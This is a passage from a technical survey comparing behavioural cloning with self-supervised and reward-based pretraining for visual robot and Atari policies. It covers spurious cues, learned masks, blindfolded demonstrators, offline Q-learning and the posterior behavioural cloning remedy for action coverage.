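| Causal-ACT, chosen mask | No extra cubes | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | No extra cubes | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| ACT, always six cubes, varied positions and colours | No extra cubes | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| ACT, one to six cubes, varied positions and colours | No extra cubes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

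Without the extra cubes, ACT still usually reached the red cube but seldom completed the transfer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, but the extra cubes never moved, so their positions alone could not predict anything. The policy may have used them as landmarks, or performed badly because the scene was unlike any in training. The test shows that irrelevant objects can strongly affect a policy, but it is less clear evidence of a spurious cue than the digit in *Pong*.

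The mask helped, but a random mask alone raised success from 0.23 to 0.48, so much of the benefit may come from training with missing features rather than from finding the right ones. The encoder also produces 153,600 features, which allows far too many possible masks to search thoroughly. Chen and colleagues prove that the causes of the action can determine the right policy even when the inputs are statistically dependent. This does not solve the problem in de Haan and colleagues' mixing test, where a single feature can contain both a cause and a cue, which no mask can separate.

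Training on more varied scenes worked best, but only when the variation resembled the test conditions. The most successful training set included scenes with just one extra cube. When every training scene had six extra cubes, changing their positions and colours raised success only to 0.34. Varying the scenes also requires new demonstrations and a good guess about what will change.

### Learning a mask from the imitation loss

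Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, avoid trial runs by learning the mask along with the policy. They multiply the input vector $s$ by a matrix $M$ that stays the same for every observation, and train both parts with the ordinary loss:

$$L(\psi, M) = \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_\psi(Ms) - a\rVert^2.$$

Each row of $M$ has positive weights that add up to 1, so increasing one input's weight reduces the weight left for others. If an input varies while the expert's action stays the same, using it adds noise to the prediction, and the loss gradients tend to reduce its weight. In the trained masks, the weights for the robot's state and the target object stayed high, while those for the background fell towards zero.

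Parekh and colleagues tested picking, pushing and rotating in simulation with 100 to 150 demonstrations per task. The changed scenes had a different table, lighting and block appearance. Every method lost at least 45% of its performance in these scenes, but TransMASK usually did best, although two of the baselines had trained on demonstrations from both scenes. The real-robot tests used 20 to 25 demonstrations per task, and the table was changed by covering it with a white sheet. On the covered table, TransMASK clearly beat standard BC but only slightly beat the best alternative. The size of its overall advantage is uncertain, because the abstract gives it as at least 30% in changed scenes and the introduction as about 9%.

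The method also needs inputs that separate relevant from irrelevant factors. Parekh and colleagues supply the outlines of individual objects, but they also include ordinary image features. These features kept small weights and probably contributed to the drop in performance in changed scenes. They also warn that in small datasets the mask may keep inputs that match the actions by chance. A more basic limit is that the brake light reduces the imitation loss, so gradients from that loss don't push the policy to ignore it.

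Even a perfect mask can hurt performance on a different task, as it would in the grid example if the blue block became the goal. The cube-transfer and TransMASK experiments changed the scene but not the task, so they did not measure this effect.

### Shortcuts in combined robot datasets

Large robot datasets can create spurious cues because laboratories collect the parts separately. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. Scenes and camera angles vary little within each part, but the parts look very different from each other. In simulation, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task found only in another part.

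For two equally large parts with no objects or camera angles in common, Xing and colleagues derive the strength of the link between $u$ and $v$ as

$$\frac{2I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within both parts, in bits. If each part has one object and one camera angle, $C = 0$ and the link has its maximum strength of 1. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each part, $C = 8$ and the strength falls to one third. But $I(u;v)$ is 1 bit in both cases, because the camera angle still reveals which part an episode comes from. Variety within the parts makes the cue less informative relative to everything else that varies, but only overlap between the parts weakens the cue itself.

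Xing and colleagues tested this in simulation by pairing one range of camera angles with one set of object positions and a second range with another set, then swapping the pairs. Policies generally relied less on camera angle as a shortcut when each half of the data was more varied and the two halves were more alike. However, more object positions did not help a policy that received no instructions, and more variety made results worse when it created new pairings. For example, one model's success on the swapped pairs fell to zero when each of ten tasks had its own camera angle, instead of the tasks sharing two angles.

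Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from its own angle. When the angles were swapped, the model succeeded only 20% of the time despite its large-scale pretraining, often carrying out the task that went with the camera angle instead of following the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75% because the angle no longer determined the task. Generating artificial views from the other angle instead raised it to 55%. Both methods require knowing which factors are correlated in the data, and Xing and colleagues did not identify the specific cues that policies learn from the full collection.

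### Blindfolded demonstrators

The remedies so far change the network's inputs or the training scenes. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, instead hide part of the task from the demonstrator but record the full observation for the network. This reverses the problem of unrecorded goals, where the demonstrator knows more than the network. A demonstrator without the hidden information has to explore, and Zisselman and colleagues argue that a way of exploring transfers to new tasks better than a direct solution does.

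Their theorem bounds the average reward that the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ loses compared with the best policy for each task $T$. With high probability, and leaving out constants,

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[J(\pi_T^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big] \lesssim RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|\mathcal{A}|\log(|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

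Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ its maximum and $H$ the number of steps. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$ measures the demonstrator's departures from optimal play, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ measures the network's errors on the training data. There are $m$ demonstrated tasks with $n$ demonstrations each, $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. The new quantity is $I$, the information about the task that the demonstrator uses to choose actions. Halving $I$ shrinks the square-root term as much as doubling the number of tasks does.

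A blindfold lowers the bound only if it does not raise $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$ too much. When the reward depends only on success, a slow route can still be optimal, so $\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}}$ can be zero. The theorem also assumes a deterministic demonstrator, a finite set of actions and new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones. Zisselman and colleagues confirm that blindfolded demonstrators explore more, but they do not measure $I$ directly.

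The first tests of the idea used two Procgen games, which generate a new level for each episode. In *Maze*, a mouse looks for cheese, and in *Heist*, the player must also collect keys and open locks. Ordinary demonstrators saw the whole level, while blindfolded ones saw only the area around their character. With 200 training levels, policies cloned from either group came close to the maximum score on those levels, but the policies cloned from blindfolded demonstrators did better on new levels in both games. A further test in *Maze*, with 100 training levels, checked whether longer demonstrations could explain the difference.

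| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrations | Total steps | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 ± 0.29 |
| Whole maze | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 ± 0.30 |
| Nearby area only | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 ± 0.47 |

More than doubling the ordinary demonstrations barely helped, so the amount of data does not explain the result.

The second test used a real robot arm that inserts pegs into matching holes. Zisselman and colleagues collected 400 demonstrations for each training shape, trained on two to five of the ten shapes and tested on all of them. The blindfold covered the hole in the demonstrator's camera view. Demonstrators who could not see the hole turned the peg through about a quarter of a full circle on average, compared with about a seventh for those who could. Policies cloned from the blindfolded demonstrators did better on new shapes than policies cloned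 from the others, especially when there were few training shapes. Another experiment, with square and star pegs, used random noise in the camera image instead of covering the hole.

| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
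| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Within each experiment, both groups had the same objective, network design and kind of recorded observation, so much of the task-specificity must have come from the demonstrators' behaviour and not from BC itself. Someone who sees the whole maze chooses each move for that particular level, and a network trained on only 100 levels can memorise which moves go with which layout or wall colour. A blindfolded player chooses each move based on the nearby walls and the route so far, a strategy that also works in other mazes. This fits the Atari finding that recordings of better play transferred less well to dissimilar games.

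The result complicates the case against narrow features. Even if a sufficient encoder for the blindfolded demonstrations discarded the distant parts of the maze or the shape of the hole, the policy could still succeed on new levels and pegs by exploring. The lost information would matter if the new task were to find the shortest route. These experiments do not test that, because the policies received no further training on the new tasks. The peg experiments also used a frozen image encoder trained on ordinary image classification, so the improvement came from the later layers. The results are therefore mainly evidence about how behaviour transfers.

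Blindfolding cannot repair an existing dataset, and it makes demonstrations longer, raising the average in *Maze* from 28.6 steps to 51.6. The policy also needs a memory of where it has searched, which could bring back the copycat problem. Each task needs its own blindfold, and Zisselman and colleagues have no general method for choosing how much to hide. With the heaviest noise, the demonstrators failed 42% of the time, and the cloned policy did worse on the training shapes than one cloned from demonstrators with a clear view.

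## Self-supervised pretraining compared with behavioural cloning

Self-supervised objectives take their training targets from the observations, so an encoder can learn about objects that no demonstrator used. But these losses do not separate useful objects from clutter, so how they compare with BC depends on what the images contain and how new the task is.

### What each loss makes the encoder keep

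Contrastive learning on images requires an encoder to keep only enough information to match altered copies of the same image. Picking one image out of a batch of 256 takes at most 8 bits, and any features that distinguish the images can supply them. If every layout in the two-block grid had a different photograph behind it, an encoder could match images by photograph alone and discard all information about the robot and both blocks.

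*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (EIRLI; Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result in *CoinRun*, a platform game. An encoder trained with SimCLR, a contrastive learning method, responded mainly to the background, whose outline shifts quickly as the player moves, and less to obstacles and gold. In *finger-spin*, a simulated control task with an almost static background, SimCLR encoders responded mainly to the moving objects.

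The choice of alterations also matters, because the loss pushes altered copies of an image towards the same features. If the alterations include rotations, the features for different finger angles become more similar, and the encoder may fail to distinguish angles that need different actions.

Reconstruction losses weight each part of an image by its area. In an 84-by-84-pixel frame with brightness from 0 to 1, leaving out a white four-pixel ball on a black background adds 4 to the total squared error, about the same as an error of 0.024 in every other pixel. Masking further reduces the benefit of representing small objects. If the ball fits inside one hidden patch, the network can't tell where it is from the visible patches. If the ball is visible, the network doesn't have to reconstruct it, so representing it only helps to rule out a ball in the hidden patches. This fits Kim and colleagues'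 finding that masked methods did worse on Atari games with small objects.

Temporal contrast favours features that capture predictable motion, but also features that stay constant within an episode and differ between episodes, such as the weather in a driving recording. The current position of a target that jumps at random does not help with the contrastive task, even if the agent needs to know it.

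Predicting future pixels requires the encoder to represent everything that changes predictably, including a moving background. Methods such as SPR instead predict the features of the next observation, so they do not need to reconstruct the background. But they can collapse, meaning that the encoder gives every observation the same features, $\phi(o) = c$. The next features are then perfectly predictable, but the encoder cannot distinguish any states. A common safeguard is to take the target features from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

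### Comparisons from 2021 to 2024

EIRLI tested whether pretraining improves imitation on ten simulated tasks. Chen and colleagues pretrained with five objectives, then updated all the weights by BC. They compared the results to BC from scratch, with and without image augmentation (random changes to the training images). The table shows results for five of the tasks.

| Task | Scratch, no augmentation | Scratch, augmentation | Best pretraining | Worst pretraining |
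|---|---|---|---|---|
| *reacher-easy* | 452 | 874 | 907 (SimCLR) | 774 (forward dynamics) |
| *cheetah-run* | 617 | 690 | 687 (SimCLR) | 458 (reconstruction) |
| *Fruitbot*, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | 15.6 (inverse dynamics) | −3.0 (forward dynamics) |
| *finger-spin* | 940 | 730 | 751 (reconstruction) | 718 (forward dynamics) |
| *MoveToRegion* | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 (inverse dynamics) | 0.81 (reconstruction) |

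No pretraining objective reliably beat behavioural cloning from scratch with good augmentation, and augmentation usually made more difference than pretraining. *MoveToRegion* is the one task where all five objectives helped significantly, but they only brought the score back to about the level of cloning without augmentation.

Chen and colleagues suggest that self-supervised features capture the most visible differences between images, but the right action often depends on small local details. In *CoinRun*, features from a reconstruction-trained encoder grouped images by expected future reward rather than by the expert's action. Pretraining was also limited in seven of the ten tasks because it had no data beyond the demonstrations used to train the final policy.

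In *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021) pretrained on 3 million steps from DQN's training logs for each of 26 Atari games, then trained an agent from rewards for only 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. Their method, SGI, combines prediction of future features, inverse dynamics and an RL objective that rewards reaching sampled goal states. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human player.

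| Pretraining | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.565 |
| Temporal contrast (ATC) | 0.204 | 0.780 |
| Forward prediction alone | 0.009 | −0.054 |
| Inverse dynamics alone | 0.411 | 0.943 |
| BC | 0.548 | 0.858 |
| Forward prediction and inverse dynamics | 0.629 | 0.978 |
| SGI (all three objectives) | 0.679 | 1.149 |

Pretraining with forward prediction alone was worse than no pretraining, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that its features had partly collapsed. Adding inverse dynamics prevented this, because the agent's action cannot be inferred from identical features. The agents probably had trouble recovering from collapse, since the pretrained encoder learned at a hundredth of the usual rate during adaptation.

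Behavioural cloning (BC) outperformed temporal contrast and ranked second to SGI among the main methods. Its features therefore supported learning from rewards, despite the theoretical risk that BC represents states with different values as the same. But every agent adapted to the same game it had pretrained on, so the experiment does not test transfer to a new task.

Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) added visual distractors in *DMC-VB*. In their hardest setting, a video plays behind a simulated robot, the camera moves at random and the robot's colour varies. They trained each encoder on up to a million steps, froze it and then trained a policy by BC on the same data. For the baseline, they trained the encoder and policy together by BC. The table gives average rewards for training on expert demonstrations.

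| Encoder training | Walker, plain | Walker, distractors | Cheetah, plain | Cheetah, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, together with the policy | 948 | 913 | 861 | 329 |
| Inverse dynamics | 947 | 883 | 824 | 250 |
| Reconstruction | 932 | 294 | 543 | 228 |
| Forward prediction of features | 59 | 33 | 155 | 13 |
| DINO, an existing image model | 594 | 33 | 254 | 120 |

Without distractors, reconstruction nearly matched BC on the walker, but its reward fell by two thirds when they were added. DINO's low scores may be partly due to the setup, because the researchers had to pad 64-pixel images to the 224 pixels DINO takes as input.

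Ortiz and colleagues tested what the encoders kept by training decoders to recover the image and the simulator's state from the frozen features. When distractors were present, the features from BC and inverse dynamics gave the worst images but the most accurate states. These images lacked the background objects and the robot's colour. This is direct evidence that cloning removes irrelevant content in practice. Removing it helped in these tests because the task stayed the same while the distractors changed.

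Two further experiments used more data for pretraining than for training the final policy. In the first, encoders pretrained on recordings of mixed quality improved policies cloned from only 20 expert demonstrations, especially with distractors. BC and inverse dynamics were about equally effective pretraining objectives.

The second used a four-legged robot in a maze with an invisible goal. The encoders learned from a million steps towards random goals, and the policy then learned from ten demonstrations with a fixed start and goal. Both objectives beat training from scratch, but BC beat inverse dynamics, the opposite of what Brandfonbrener and colleagues had found with hidden goals. This is possibly because a walking robot's next joint movements depend heavily on its posture, whatever its destination. Hiding the goal would then obscure the direction of travel, but BC could still predict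 much of the joint movement from posture.

### Task information as a filter

If an encoder has limited capacity and most of each image is irrelevant, learning only what affects actions can be an advantage even on new tasks. Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, state when this should work. They train one encoder on $N$ tasks with a separate head for each. If task $i$ requires the part $S_i$ of the state, the encoder should support any new task for which

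$$S_{\text{new}} \subseteq S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_N .$$

In the two-block grid, demonstrations of walking to the red block do not meet this condition for the blue-block task, and they do not meet Chan and colleagues' diversity condition either.

Yamada and colleagues compared task-based and self-supervised pretraining in four visually cluttered simulations: a walking robot and a robot arm with videos playing behind them, the shooting game *Doom*, and city driving. The walking robot learned to run after its encoder was pretrained on standing and walking, and the car learned a long route after pretraining on turns and junctions. With frozen encoders, agents using task-based features learned up to twice as efficiently as those using self-supervised ones. BC and offline RL were the best sources of task information. Temporal contrast was the strongest self-supervised method, but it fell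 well behind the task-based methods everywhere except *Doom*, which has fewer distractors.

Small networks used as probes again showed why. On the walking robot, they identified the background video perfectly from self-supervised features but not from BC features, while BC features let them predict joint positions more accurately. Transferring the whole cloned policy worked poorly except for running, which resembles walking, so the benefit on the other tasks came from the features and not from the demonstrated behaviour.

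These results do not contradict the case against BC, because the new tasks mostly required things that were already relevant to the training tasks. In the robot-arm simulation, for example, every object in the six new tasks had appeared in at least one of the 15 training tasks. Spreading a fixed amount of data over more tasks also improved transfer, as the condition predicts.

Zang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the filter also helps on the demonstrated task itself. Their method, BPR, trains the encoder $\phi$ and a temporary head $f$ to predict the direction of the demonstrator's action:

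$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[2 - 2\,\frac{f(\phi(o))\cdot a}{\lVert f(\phi(o))\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}\right].$$

BPR trains an offline RL agent on frozen features. Across 16 control tasks, its interquartile mean score was 90.0, compared with 44.9 for a contrastive objective, 42.8 for inverse dynamics and 18.6 for forward prediction.

With mild visual distractors, BPR raised a simulated cheetah's return from 425 to 710 when the distractors were the same as in training, and from 45 to 113 when they changed. When the strongest distractors changed, BPR made no clear difference (18.9 without it and 16.7 with it). The filter had learned to ignore particular distractors, but it did not always ignore new ones.

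Zang and colleagues also prove that BPR preserves an RL method's guarantee of improving on the demonstrator, apart from the error in cloning the demonstrator. The proof does not cover agents that estimate values from BPR features, for the reason given by the theory of state abstraction, but agents in their experiments successfully estimated values from these features.

### Updating all the weights

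The fourth premise in the case against BC is that adaptation cannot easily recover what pretraining dropped. If updating all the weights made up for a poor encoder, the choice of pretraining objective would matter much less.

Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, tested this with three encoders pretrained on large sets of real-world images and video. They used BC to train policies on two simulated robot-hand tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task and two camera views. The table gives average success rates.

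| Encoder and main pretraining objective | Frozen | All weights updated | All weights updated, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR, image contrast | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| MVP, masked reconstruction | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| R3M, temporal contrast and language | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| Small network, no pretraining | – | 19.4% | 63.1% |

Augmentation alone raised the untrained network to about the level of the best frozen encoder. The gap between the best and worst pretrained encoders grew from 20 percentage points when frozen to 49 with full updates and augmentation. Not all of this gap comes from the pretraining objectives, since the encoders also learned from different datasets, and MVP uses a vision transformer, which is harder to fine-tune than the residual networks in the other two. In a separate set of control tasks with only ten demonstrations each, frozen encoders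 did slightly better than training from scratch.

Earlier results also show that the effects of poor pretraining can be hard to undo. Forward-dynamics pretraining in EIRLI left performance on *Fruitbot* far below training from scratch, even though EIRLI updated every weight. Full updates can also damage good features. With SGI, updating the encoder at the normal learning rate gave a median score of 0.429, compared with 0.499 when it was frozen and 0.679 when it was updated at a lower rate. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that large changes early in adaptation overwrite useful features.

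Robot experiments make a stronger case for updating all the pretrained weights. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares ways of using DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. With DINOv2 frozen, the policy succeeded 77.2% of the time, about the same as a vision transformer trained from scratch (78.1%). Updating all the weights raised success to 97.0%. A probe for action-relevant detail explained 81% of the variance when all the weights were updated, but only 24% when the encoder was frozen. Pretraining therefore helped a great deal, but only when cloning also updated the encoder's weights.

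A policy trained on a frozen encoder can perform poorly even when the encoder's features contain the information it needs. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) reports that a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations on frozen features struggled to open a drawer. A goal-conditioned policy that used the same frozen encoder, but was trained on 10,000 episodes of varied play, did best on that task. The features must therefore have contained enough information to open the drawer, but 50 demonstrations were apparently too few for the first policy to learn to use it.

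These studies do not fully settle the fourth premise for BC, because most of the fully updated encoders came from self-supervised pretraining. Schwarzer and colleagues updated a BC encoder, but only on the game it was pretrained on. In the closest test on new tasks, Yamada and colleagues found no substantial difference between freezing and updating their encoders, including the BC one. Their new tasks needed little that the training tasks had not already required, so updating the encoders had little to recover.

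### Combining and separating the two kinds of information

SGI was an early example of combining objectives so that one makes up for another's weakness. Newer methods for robots use the demonstrated actions within a contrastive loss. *CLASS* (2025) uses action sequences to supervise contrastive pretraining of the image encoder, and its tests vary the camera position and the colours of objects. In principle, supervision from actions lets the encoder learn that two images call for the same behaviour even if they look different. Like BC, it could also lead the encoder to represent two images as the same when they differ only in something a later task needs.

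*CLAMP* (2026) uses a contrastive objective to pretrain on several 3D views of a scene together with the robot's actions, then fine-tunes a policy by imitation. In simulation, these policies generally did substantially better than the baselines, which included policies pretrained on the same dataset without the contrastive objective, one of them a VLA with the π0 architecture. This is the most direct recent evidence that adding a contrastive objective can improve on imitation alone, although the 3D inputs may account for some of the gain.

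Another approach stores the two kinds of information separately. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) trains one model for the task and another for distractors. In one test, the robot had to move a blue block to a goal among similar-looking blocks. Dreamer, a standard method with a single model, mistook a yellow distractor for the target, while the separate task model isolated the blue block and the goal. If the yellow block later became the target, the distractor model might still hold the block's position, which a BC encoder could have dropped.

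Separating task from appearance requires knowing which parts of an image an agent depends on. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) measured this for RL agents that search simulated houses for an object, such as a bed. They changed one visual feature at a time while keeping the floor plan, object positions and agent's starting points the same. None of the agents used BC, and the paper proposes no new training method.

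New wall, floor and ceiling surfaces lowered average success from 0.94 to 0.66, while added clutter made no difference. An agent trained from scratch dropped from 0.94 to 0.58 when the goal object was swapped for another of the same type, because it had learned to recognise one particular bed or fridge. The swap shifted the image's colour distribution by only about one level out of 255.

The pretraining objective affected how well agents coped with visual changes. With all the changes combined, agents using a frozen masked-reconstruction encoder succeeded 25% of the time. Agents using I-JEPA, which has the same architecture but predicts the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels, succeeded 37% of the time. Agents using DINOv2 reached 66%, though it is a larger model trained on more images, and 83% when they also learned a model of the environment and planned with it. Changing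 the surfaces lowered success even for the agents that planned, perhaps partly because each agent had trained in a single house, where the surfaces served as landmarks.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest training encoders on pairs of views like theirs, which differ in appearance but have the same layout, goal location and action results. This would work much like contrastive learning on images, with alterations chosen to leave the task unchanged. They have not tested the idea, and they say the objective should depend on the task so that the encoder keeps whatever identifies the goal. For example, a robot in the two-block grid could not identify which block to walk to if its encoder had been trained to ignore the blocks' colours.

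## Reward in pretraining and after it

Rewards can shape a network's features during pretraining by changing what the encoder has to represent, or they can improve a cloned policy afterwards. After cloning, rewards can only teach the policy about actions it tries, so their effect depends on how behavioural cloning spreads probability among the possible actions.

### What a value function must represent

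A value function gives the long-run reward to expect from each action. In the grid with two blocks, suppose that reaching the red block earns 1 and that each step of delay multiplies this reward by 0.9. If the block is $d$ steps away and the robot moves well afterwards, the possible moves have the values

$$\text{towards the block: } 0.9^{\,d-1}, \qquad \text{into a wall: } 0.9^{\,d}, \qquad \text{away from the block: } 0.9^{\,d+1}.$$

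A correct move is worth 1 when the block is one step away and 0.48 when it is eight steps away, so a value function can't merge the two layouts as a behavioural cloning encoder can. It also has to assign values to moves the expert never made.

If the expert always takes the single best action, an encoder trained on values must keep at least as much information as BC requires, though it can still discard information about the blue block.

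The extra information is specific to the reward. If a new task subtracted a small amount of reward for every step the robot took, the best moves would stay the same but every value would change. The value function would have to be relearned, while the cloned policy would still work. Similarly, aiming at the nearest enemy works in many shooting games, but the value of a shot depends on each game's scoring and the lives remaining. This may be why offline Q-learning scored highest on familiar games in Atari-PB but below BC on similar games after adaptation by cloning.

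Unlike BC, Q-learning can combine the good parts of different attempts. If one recording reaches a key and then fails, and another starts near the key and reaches the exit, Q-learning can learn the whole route.

### Offline Q-learning across many games

That ability matters most when the recordings are poor. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) trained one network on 40 Atari games, with a separate output layer for each game. Its method, scaled Q-learning, uses a large image network and predicts a distribution over future rewards. The play in the first fifth of DQN's training logs averaged 51% of the human reference score. Trained on this data, scaled Q-learning reached 77.8%, while Decision Transformer reached 30.6% with more than twice as many parameters. BC also did poorly. On the complete logs, which averaged 93.5%, scaled Q-learning and Decision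 Transformer scored almost the same, at 114.1% and 111.8%.

The researchers then reused the encoder for five new games, with 1% of DQN's data for each. Scaled Q-learning did 82% better on average than the other methods, and 45% better than the same network without pretraining. The other pretrained methods were Decision Transformer, a contrastive method and masked reconstruction, so this test did not compare value-based pretraining with plain BC. The masked-reconstruction encoder also had a different architecture and stayed frozen. Scaled Q-learning beat BC in a later test by Cheng and colleagues.

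Learning from new play was harder than learning from recordings. The pretrained network adapted quickly to altered versions of three familiar games, including a *Breakout* mode that hides most of the bricks. After 3 million frames, it outperformed a DQN agent that had trained on one game for 50 million frames. But none of the pretrained encoders worked well on *Space Invaders*, which was new to the network. The researchers suspect that the agents did not explore effectively, which they don't need to do when they have recordings of the new game.

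Other pretrained RL agents have adapted to new games by playing them. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer* (2022) used recordings from several games to pretrain an agent that learns a model of its environment, then trained it further on different games. Pretraining improved the mean score by 23% over the same kind of agent trained from scratch, and by as much as 71% in some cases.

The variety of the pretraining tasks also matters when the agent learns from rewards. *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* pretrained an agent on several variants of one Atari game and tested it on others. With the total amount of data fixed, agents that had seen more variants generalised better, and some of this advantage could remain after 200 million frames of further training. Agents needed larger networks to make use of many variants.

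### Offline Q-learning on a real robot

*Pre-Training for Robots* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2022) makes a more direct comparison with BC. The researchers pretrained both methods on the same human demonstrations with the same network architecture, then adapted each to new tasks with 10 to 15 demonstrations. The demonstrations contained no rewards, so the researchers gave the last three steps of each one a reward of 1 and every other step 0. The table shows successful attempts on a real robot arm.

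| New task | What differed from pretraining | BC | Offline Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put sushi in a metal pot | The pot | 0/30 | 14/30 |
| Open a door | The door and kitchen | 10/20 | 12/20 |
| Take a croissant from a bowl | The task and kitchen | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| Put a sweet potato on a plate | The task and kitchen | 1/20 | 7/20 |
| Put a knife in a pot | The task and kitchen | 2/10 | 4/10 |
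| Put a cucumber in a pot | The task and kitchen | 0/10 | 5/10 |

On the last four tasks combined, offline Q-learning succeeded 23 times out of 50 and BC six times. BC pretraining helped a little, since cloning only the new demonstrations succeeded once. Policies cloned on features from other pretraining methods succeeded once with R3M and four times with masked reconstruction.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of the pretrained features, because each method also used its own objective during adaptation. The order of training mattered too. When Kumar and colleagues trained on the old and new demonstrations together from the start, offline Q-learning succeeded seven times on these four tasks and BC eight times. They also had to modify the value network. A human demonstrator's action is usually easy to predict from the image, so the network's ratings tended not to depend on the action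 it was supposed to rate. Feeding the action into every fully connected layer reduced this problem.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the gain to critical decisions. BC treats every step alike, but a small error just before a grasp does much more harm than one on the way to the object. Their cloned policies often closed the gripper too early or in the wrong place. To test the explanation, they weighted the BC loss using the value function $Q$ from the finished Q-learning policy:

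$$w(s,a) \propto \exp\!\big(Q(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q(s,a')\big).$$

The weight is largest when $Q$ rates the demonstrated action as the best available. Weighting raised BC's successes from zero to five out of ten on the cucumber task and from three to six on the croissant task, close to offline Q-learning's five and seven. The value function was therefore useful for choosing which examples to copy. But the weights also reduce the influence of poor demonstrated actions, so the test doesn't show that identifying critical moments was the main benefit.

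### Action coverage

Demonstrations often have no rewards, so developers commonly clone first and use RL afterwards. RL fine-tuning lets the policy act, scores the results and makes successful actions more likely, so it can't reinforce an action that the policy never takes.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, turn this requirement into a definition. A pretrained policy $\pi$ has action coverage with parameter $\gamma > 0$ if

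$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi_E(a \mid s)$$

for every state $s$, action $a$ and time step, where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. If $\gamma = 0.1$, the pretrained policy may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a particular action. Coverage does not guarantee that RL will succeed, but in some environments RL cannot even match the demonstrator without it.

When the states and actions are few enough to count, BC simply copies the observed frequencies:

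$$\hat\pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the state and $n(s,a)$ the number of times the demonstrator took the action there. Suppose the demonstrations visit a state ten times and the demonstrator takes the four possible actions 9, 1, 0 and 0 times. BC gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. But an action that the demonstrator takes 5% of the time will be missing from ten visits with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, but a probability of one in a million is little better in practice.

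Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can make improvement impossible. They construct a pair of environments in which a small dataset leaves out a necessary action at least half the time. When that happens, no policy restricted to the actions BC takes can match the demonstrator, and no amount of practice with the cloned policy can reveal the best way to act.

Choosing a random action some of the time restores coverage, but at a price. With 10% random actions, about 65% of ten-step episodes include at least one. The cost is the same in states where thousands of demonstrations leave no doubt about what to do. To preserve BC's performance guarantee, the amount of noise must therefore shrink as the dataset grows. Up to constants, the policy may then need

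$$\frac{A\,T}{H^2 S \log T}$$

times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce a particular action. Here $A$ and $S$ are the numbers of actions and states, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $T$ is the number of demonstrations.

### The posterior remedy

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness where the demonstrations leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. Before seeing any data, they treat every possible action distribution as equally likely. Averaging over the distributions that could have produced the data then gives

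$$\hat\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}.$$

In the example with ten visits, the probabilities become 10/14, 2/14, 1/14 and 1/14, so each unseen action has a probability of about 7%. If the demonstrator had taken the same action on all of 1,000 visits, the other three would have a combined probability of 3/1,004, or about 0.3%.

The policy in their main theorem mixes this posterior with BC:

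$$\hat\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\pi_{\text{BC}} + \alpha\,\hat\pi_{\text{post}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\max\{A,\,H,\,\log(HT)\}}.$$

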